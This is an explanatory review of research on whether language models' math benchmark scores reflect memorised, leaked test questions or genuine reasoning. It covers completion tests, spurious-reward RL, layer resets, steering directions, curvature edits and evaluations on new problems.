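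### Completing test questions from memory

A better prompt doesn't explain why the untrained model does so well on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues suspected contamination, so they gave models only the first part of each question. They recorded how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. One question asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the part before 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and correctly answered 7, while Llama3.1-8B invented a different question.

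The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a chat template, as percentages. The last column gives Llama3.1-8B's completion rate for comparison.

| Benchmark | Rest of question completed from first 60% | Correct answer from first 60% | Correct answer from full question | Llama: rest completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
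| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

A model is very unlikely to guess the exact wording of half of the unseen endings, so many MATH-500 questions must have been in the training data. On AIME 2024, the model scored the same with 60 per cent of each question as with all of it. It completed none of the questions on the two newest benchmarks.

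The test shows that a model has memorised a question, and often its answer, but not that the model relies on memory when it sees the whole question, because it might also be able to solve the problem. A low completion rate is also hard to interpret in a model trained for chat. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32 per cent of the MATH-500 questions, while the chat-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8 per cent. Further training may have taught the chat model to respond to a partial question instead of continuing it, without removing what it had memorised.

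### Random rewards on new arithmetic

If leaked questions explain the gains, random rewards shouldn't help on questions that can't have leaked. To get such questions, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, with between 1 and 20 steps. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 5-step expressions and another on 700 10-step expressions, then tested each on 300 others.

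Exact answers were rare because many results were long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For an answer a and a true value b, it was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 200.4 when the true value is 200 loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.001 for the relative error, and earns 0.799.

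With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the expressions grew from 5 to 10 steps. When the researchers inverted the reward, performance collapsed. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics.

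The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve every kind of mathematics, but it is weaker evidence that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorised questions. The generated arithmetic is new, but it also differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Writing Python may help a model organise a word problem but not evaluate an expression that is already written out, so the result also fits Shao and colleagues' account. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are a closer comparison because they are two years of the same exam. The much smaller gains on the 2025 exam support the contamination explanation, although each exam has only 30 questions.

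Leaked questions may explain part of the gain on MATH-500 but probably not the gain on MinervaMath. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of MinervaMath's 272 questions when given the first 60 per cent of each question's text. Yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that MinervaMath was one of the two benchmarks with the largest gains from spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated to sound reasoning.

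### The search for a memory circuit

Yan and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the mechanism that retrieves memorised answers, and compared the model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times.

This definition assumes what the study is meant to show, because any question that RL helped the model solve counts as leaked. One example asks for a + b when the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 takes the form a < x < b. In the successful run, the model correctly finds that x lies between −1 and 5 and adds the two to get 4. In the failed run, it doesn't add 1 to the upper limit and gets 3. This looks like an ordinary algebra slip, and the model could have succeeded without remembering the answer.

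The labels are also unstable. The untrained model should score zero on leaked questions, since it got them all wrong at first, but in later tests it scored 78 per cent on those from MATH-500. Random sampling or a change in settings could produce this difference. Either way, RL accounts for only the 20-point gap between that score and the trained model's 98 per cent.

The team first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. During training with wrong-answer rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret Qwen's pattern as a sign of memorisation. But a model that solves more problems will usually give the correct answers a higher probability, whether it recalls them or works them out.

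To locate the mechanism, they used path patching (here, activation patching from the trained model into the untrained one) on each layer and measured how much accuracy recovered. Copying the outputs of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, helped much more than copying those of attention heads. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They also measured how much each block's weight matrices affect the output distribution. This effect began to rise around layers 18 to 20 and peaked at layers 21 and 22.

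Yan and colleagues think that layers 18 to 20, which they named the "Functional Anchor", trigger retrieval, and that the layers from 21 on, the "Structural Adapters", adjust the activations to carry the retrieved answer. The patching results don't single out the Anchor, because recovery was about as high in earlier layers. A probe separated leaked from stable questions best at layer 20, but it might have been detecting difficulty, because the leaked questions were defined as those the untrained model had failed.

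### Resetting the Anchor and Adapter layers

The layer resets are a more direct test. The researchers put the untrained model's weights back into some of the trained model's blocks, or kept the trained weights only in certain layers and reset the rest. The table gives accuracy on leaked questions in per cent, with a dash where the paper's text gives no figure:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
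|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 | 50 |
| After RL | 98 | 88 |
| After RL, Anchor (18–20) reset | 86 | 72 |
| After RL, Adapter (21–22) reset | 92 | 78 |
| Only Anchor kept from RL | – | 42 |
| Only Adapter kept from RL | 80 | 32 |
| Both kept from RL | – | 46 |

Resetting the Anchor removed 12 of the 20 points that RL had added on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. Resetting the Adapter removed 6 and 10 points, respectively. Yan and colleagues conclude that the Anchor matters more, but the Anchor has three layers and the Adapter has two. Per layer, the losses on MinervaMath are almost the same, at 5.3 and 5 points. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests samples of 50 questions, so the difference between the two resets may be three questions on each benchmark. Resetting three layers elsewhere in the network would test whether the Anchor matters more than other layers.

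The last three rows are evidence against a self-contained memory circuit. If layers 18 to 22 were enough to retrieve the answers, adding their RL-trained weights to the untrained model should raise its score. Instead, the score on MinervaMath fell from 50 to 46 per cent. Yan and colleagues describe the two groups as a collaborative circuit because keeping both gave a better score than keeping either alone, but all three versions did worse than the untrained model. The trained layers may work only together with changes elsewhere in the network. Yan and colleagues accept that the shortcut is "partially distributed".

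The evidence for the Anchor is stronger in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where resetting the same layers reduced accuracy on 38 leaked MATH-500 questions from 39.5 to 2.6 per cent. However, the trained model should by definition have solved all 38 questions, and it solved only 15.

### The constant score on LiveMathBench

Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as a control because its questions had not leaked. Accuracy stayed at 70 per cent in every reset condition. They say this is because the Anchor stores knowledge of leaked questions, so resetting it leaves general reasoning intact.

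A simpler explanation is that the resets had no gain to remove, because RL probably added little or nothing on these questions. One condition keeps the trained weights in only two layers, so the model is almost the untrained one, yet it still scores 70 per cent. That score must come from a selected subset, since the trained model scored only 21 per cent on all 100 questions. The resets had a larger effect on LiveMathBench questions that the model had solved both before and after RL. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two sets of questions, but the larger effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that these layers matter only for memorised answers.

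The researchers also changed the strength of ten neurons per layer. In layer 18, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy on the leaked benchmarks by 3.8 per cent, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4 per cent. But the researchers had chosen these neurons partly because they promoted tokens in the correct answer, so amplifying them could help even if the model had worked the answer out rather than memorised it. In the full set of results, scores also varied at least as widely in some of the earliest layers.

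Finally, they built an audit in which a probe at layer 19 determines when to suppress such neurons. It suppressed them on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, which turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones. This is some evidence that a minority of the gains depend on these neurons. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench didn't change because the probe never triggered suppression there.

### Consequences for other studies of Qwen models

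The evidence that test questions leaked is much stronger than the evidence that a particular circuit retrieves them. The leaks alone affect how to interpret many other experiments, because much of the evidence about reasoning from model internals comes from Qwen2.5 models tested on MATH-500. A steering vector that raises such a model's score may improve its reasoning, but it may also help it recall a solution or have the same effect as placeholder text in the prompt.

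Leaked questions can also affect comparisons that give models many tries at each question. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the base models that Yue and colleagues sampled, could complete 13 per cent of AIME 2024 questions when given the first 60 per cent of their text, so it may have memorised some of the questions it solved. Leaks are less likely to have affected Wen and colleagues' result on AIME 2025, or experiments that generate their own problems, such as those with Countdown. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML in 2026 recommends testing several model families and using spurious rewards as a control. If random rewards raise a score almost as much as correct ones, the gain can't be attributed to rewarding correct answers.

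On new arithmetic, RL with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past its best of 16 attempts, and on AIME 2025 correct rewards clearly beat the alternatives. The results above therefore don't show that RL with correct rewards only retrieves memorised answers. With correct rewards, code reasoning at first became more common, as it did with spurious rewards, but then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

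The gains also depend on the starting model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 experiment with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the gains were marginal. That model already scored above 82 per cent with or without the chat template, so there was no large prompt-related loss for training to recover. The random-reward results are therefore better evidence about the weak scores of base models than about the gap between instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

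## Telling recall from reasoning

A model that completes a test question word for word, as Qwen2.5 models did with many MATH-500 questions, must have memorised it. Memory can also help with questions that a model has never seen. The model might recall a finished answer or a solution template, which is a fixed series of operations that it fills with new numbers. It might instead apply a learned procedure, working out from the text which operations a new problem needs.

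A word problem from GSM8K illustrates the difference. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Together they have 20 + 80 + 160, or 260. The table adds two altered versions and gives the total that each method would produce:

| Version | Seattle | Charleston | Toulouse | Recalled answer | Recalled template | Applied procedure |
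|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 4 × Seattle | 2 × Charleston | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Changed numbers | 35 | 3 × Seattle | 4 × Charleston | 260 | 560 | 560 |
| Changed structure | 35 | 3 × Seattle | 4 × Seattle | 260 | 560 | 280 |

A correct answer to the original problem doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer, recalled a template, or reasoned. Changing the numbers shows whether it recalled the answer, but not whether it recalled a template. Changing the structure tests for a recalled template too, but only if the model has no other template that fits. Training data probably contains many problems in which two quantities are multiples of a third, so a model that has learned many templates would also reach 280.

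Choosing the right template from a problem's wording is much of what people mean by reasoning. A general procedure also depends on memory, even if only to recall 4 × 35. The habit of working step by step comes from training text too, which is why Wang and colleagues could edit the data to make the word "chicken" trigger it. Wrong answers are often more informative than right ones. An answer of 560 to the last version suggests the model used the old template, while 290 would probably be a slip.

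### A direction between reasoning and memory

A model's activations may differ depending on whether it is about to recall an answer or work one out. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in their instruction-tuned versions (*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*).

The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, a multilingual version of it, and the part of MMLU-Pro that GPT-4o had rated as needing more reasoning than memory. The memory questions came from the rest of MMLU-Pro, PopQA (a set of factual questions), and Chinese humanities exams. The team recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything, and subtracted the average activation for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions.

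The resulting direction separated the two groups in all four base models. In Llama 3 8B, the questions' positions along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

Hong and colleagues then steered the base models, adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on memory questions. They tuned the strength on separate questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after steering:

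| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Steering the models one way along the direction helped on one half of MMLU-Pro, and steering them the opposite way helped on the other half, so the direction has some effect on how the models answer. The gains on GSM8K were much smaller, between 0.8 and 4.1 points. These results compare steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models steered in random directions.

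Hong and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in 100 GSM8K problems to make 5,000 new ones. Subtracting the direction lowered accuracy more on these than on the originals, and a small subtraction slightly raised the GSM8K score. They suspect that the models had partly memorised GSM8K. This is plausible, but the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, in which case any disturbance to the models would reduce accuracy more.

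Their suspicion that the models answer GSM8K from memory also creates a problem for the direction, because GSM8K was in the reasoning group. If they are right and the direction still puts GSM8K on the reasoning side, it separates types of question rather than ways of answering them.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much the type of question matters by building a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B from 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, matched for length. The direction separated the two sets with 99.75 per cent accuracy, but a simple classifier that used only the words in each question reached 96 per cent. A direction that tracked only whether a question looks like a mathematics problem would therefore do almost as well as one that tracked reasoning.

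Nabi then compared this model with a version that someone else had trained with GRPO. A direction computed for the GRPO version still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the original direction was only 0.45. In other studies, RL altered next-token probabilities at few positions, so a change this large may mean that the two models differ in more than their RL training.

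The result matters for Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), who computed a direction of this kind before RL and kept it fixed. In *Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, they gave higher rewards to varied answers on the reasoning side of the direction and lower rewards to answers on the memory side. Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way scored 83.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 77.4 with ordinary GRPO and 79.3 with a method that rewards variety without the direction. The direction seems useful in training, but that doesn't establish what it represents, because rewarding answers that look more like mathematics and less like trivia might have the same effect.

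### Weights that serve few texts or many

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked at the weights instead of the activations. The team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Suppose a researcher nudges a trained model's weights by a small amount δ in some direction. The model's average prediction error, or loss, rises by roughly

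$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\delta^2$$

where c is the curvature in that direction. High curvature means that a small nudge does a lot of damage.

For a single memorised text, curvature tends to be high in a few directions because the model needs precise weights to reproduce the text. Different texts depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts nearly removes these peaks. If one text has a curvature of 50 in some direction and 999 others have none, the average is 0.05, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts has an average of 1. Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few texts depend on a direction.

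Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens, using an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, it requires two averages, one over the inputs a and one over the gradients g at the output:

$$A = \operatorname{mean}(a a^{\top}), \qquad G = \operatorname{mean}(g g^{\top})$$

Each pair of eigenvectors, one from G and one from A, defines a rank-1 piece of the matrix, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates that piece's curvature. In three late layers of OLMo-2-7B, which is not a reasoning model, the researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest.

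Before the edit, the model exactly reproduced 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages. Afterwards it reproduced 3.4 per cent. Exact recall of historical quotations fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
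| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The sheep problem comes from this study. After the edit, the model wrote the same steps as before and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its arithmetic, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text. In the second case, the edit removed part of the model's ability to reason.

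The results for facts show the same difficulty more clearly. Accuracy hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent for the chief executives of companies, even though both require recall. The method thus separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, which only partly matches the division between reasoning and memory. It will classify a fact that comes up often enough as general, and a reasoning skill that few texts need as memorisation.

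The evidence that logic survived is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Some of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that had lost part of its ability could keep much of its score by guessing. In one example of an improvement, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as False, where the original model had answered True. But the edited model still made the original's mistake of treating "False or not (True)" as True, which happened not to affect the result.

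Neither Hong's team nor Merullo's tested a reasoning model, and no one seems to have used either method to compare a reasoning model with its instruction-tuned counterpart. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct would be a good pair for the curvature edit, since their training data is public. If Think's lead over Instruct depends on memorised text, the lead should shrink after the edit. The test problems would need to avoid arithmetic, because the edit would probably make both models worse at it.

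### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Behavioural tests don't require access to the weights, so researchers can also use them on closed models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) is the best-known early example. It compared DeepSeek-R1 with the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off.

The results on existing benchmarks were hard to interpret. When both kinds of model could use the same number of tokens, their pass@k on MATH-500 was similar, but the reasoning models did better on AIME 2024 and led by a wider margin on AIME 2025. The gap could have widened because the newer exam demanded more reasoning or because the older benchmarks had leaked into training data. People had scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which suggested a leak.

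Shojaee and colleagues therefore turned to four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, the instruction-tuned models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-difficulty puzzles, the reasoning models did better even with equal token budgets. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero, though the reasoning models' accuracy did so at a slightly higher difficulty. The team concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

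A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the tests had confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. On the first point, a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks requires 32,767 moves. At five tokens per move, the list alone would take about 164,000 tokens, well over the limit of 64,000. The Apple team had noticed that models began to write less while still far below the limit. According to the reply, the models had some awareness of how much they could write. Neither account fully settles why the traces became shorter.

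The puzzles were also a poor test of recall. Their exact solutions may not be in the training data, but the general method for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example. A model could succeed by recalling this method, and could fail by making one wrong move in a thousand even if it understood it.

Later results have made the paper mainly of historical interest. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models soon reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Failures on long puzzles in 2025 are no longer a good guide to what such models can do, but the paper's finding that extra reasoning helps most at medium difficulty may still hold for the models it tested.

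### Real and invented facts

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) compared a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, with its instruction-tuned counterpart, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They then made ten copies of each article with invented names, dates and numbers, but kept the structure and the required reasoning the same. This is like the sheep problem with changed numbers, except that the names change too.

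On questions that needed reasoning, Think scored 15.0 points higher than Instruct with the real articles and 12.6 points higher with the invented ones. About 84 per cent of its advantage therefore remained when it couldn't have memorised the facts. Tighidet and colleagues emphasise the 2.4-point drop in the advantage, and conclude that training in long chains of thought raises accuracy but doesn't make a model more robust.

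Their detailed results suggest a more favourable reading. The table gives the change in accuracy on reasoning questions, in points, when invented facts replaced real ones:

| Type of question | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes with the facts | −8.1 | −7.8 |
| The answer stays the same | −3.2 | −6.0 |
| The article doesn't contain the answer | −5.5 | +4.2 |

Think's larger overall loss comes entirely from the last row, where the correct response is to decline to answer. When the article did contain the answer, Think's loss was about the same as Instruct's or smaller.

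Neither model often fell back on a remembered answer. When the models got a reasoning question about invented facts wrong, Think gave the real-world answer 1.0 per cent of the time and Instruct 2.5 per cent. Familiar facts evidently help in some less direct way, perhaps because well-known names are easier to keep track of than invented ones. More reasoning didn't remove the effect in another model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its gap between real and invented articles was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort, and the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

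These results are good evidence that Think's advantage over Instruct doesn't come mainly from recalling finished answers. They can't show whether recalled templates contribute, because a template that fits the real article also fits the invented one.

### Unpublished and open problems

The strongest evidence against recall comes from problems whose answers nobody had published. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such calculations from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The answers are numbers or sequences that a model is very unlikely to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could run code and search the web, solved 49. Without web search, it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46.

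Several of Astra's answers first looked wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts checked, they found errors in their own work, and Astra's answers were right. A model that had somehow seen the experts' solutions would have been more likely to repeat the errors. (Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out leaks.)

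The models still rely heavily on recall. Most of the problems adapt a calculation from a published paper, and many require detailed formulas from the literature. The agents did nearly as well without web search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of that literature. As in the sheep problem, a model can recall the template but must change it correctly.

For example, one problem concerns a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published calculation uses five dimensions. Astra adapted the equations and solved them numerically. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which had web access, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. This is the same kind of error as answering 560 to the last sheep problem. It suggests that stronger and weaker models may differ more in whether they notice that a recalled method doesn't fit than in what they recall.

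Solving open problems in mathematics is stronger evidence of reasoning, because no one had a solution to adapt. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that they can, along with a formal version.

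A model could have guessed that the answer was yes, but it couldn't have recalled the proof, because none existed. In some cases the method probably didn't come from a person either, since some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, according to Chandra and colleagues. But a new proof can combine known lemmas and techniques, and its novelty doesn't show how the model found the combination.

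These successes don't explain why reasoning models outperform instruction-tuned ones. The physics test didn't include instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and a single proof offers no comparison. Astra and Opus are also closed, so outside researchers can't look for a reasoning direction in their activations or edit their weights. Astra also does some of its computation in loops that produce no text to read.

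The physics problems could still help researchers study the mechanism, because two of the models that Chandra and colleagues tested have public weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems with web search and 25 without it, while GLM 5.3 solved 21 with it and 26 without. Researchers could record these models' activations when they correctly adapt a published method and when they copy one unchanged. Both groups would be physics calculations, so a direction that separated them couldn't simply reflect the difference between mathematics and trivia.
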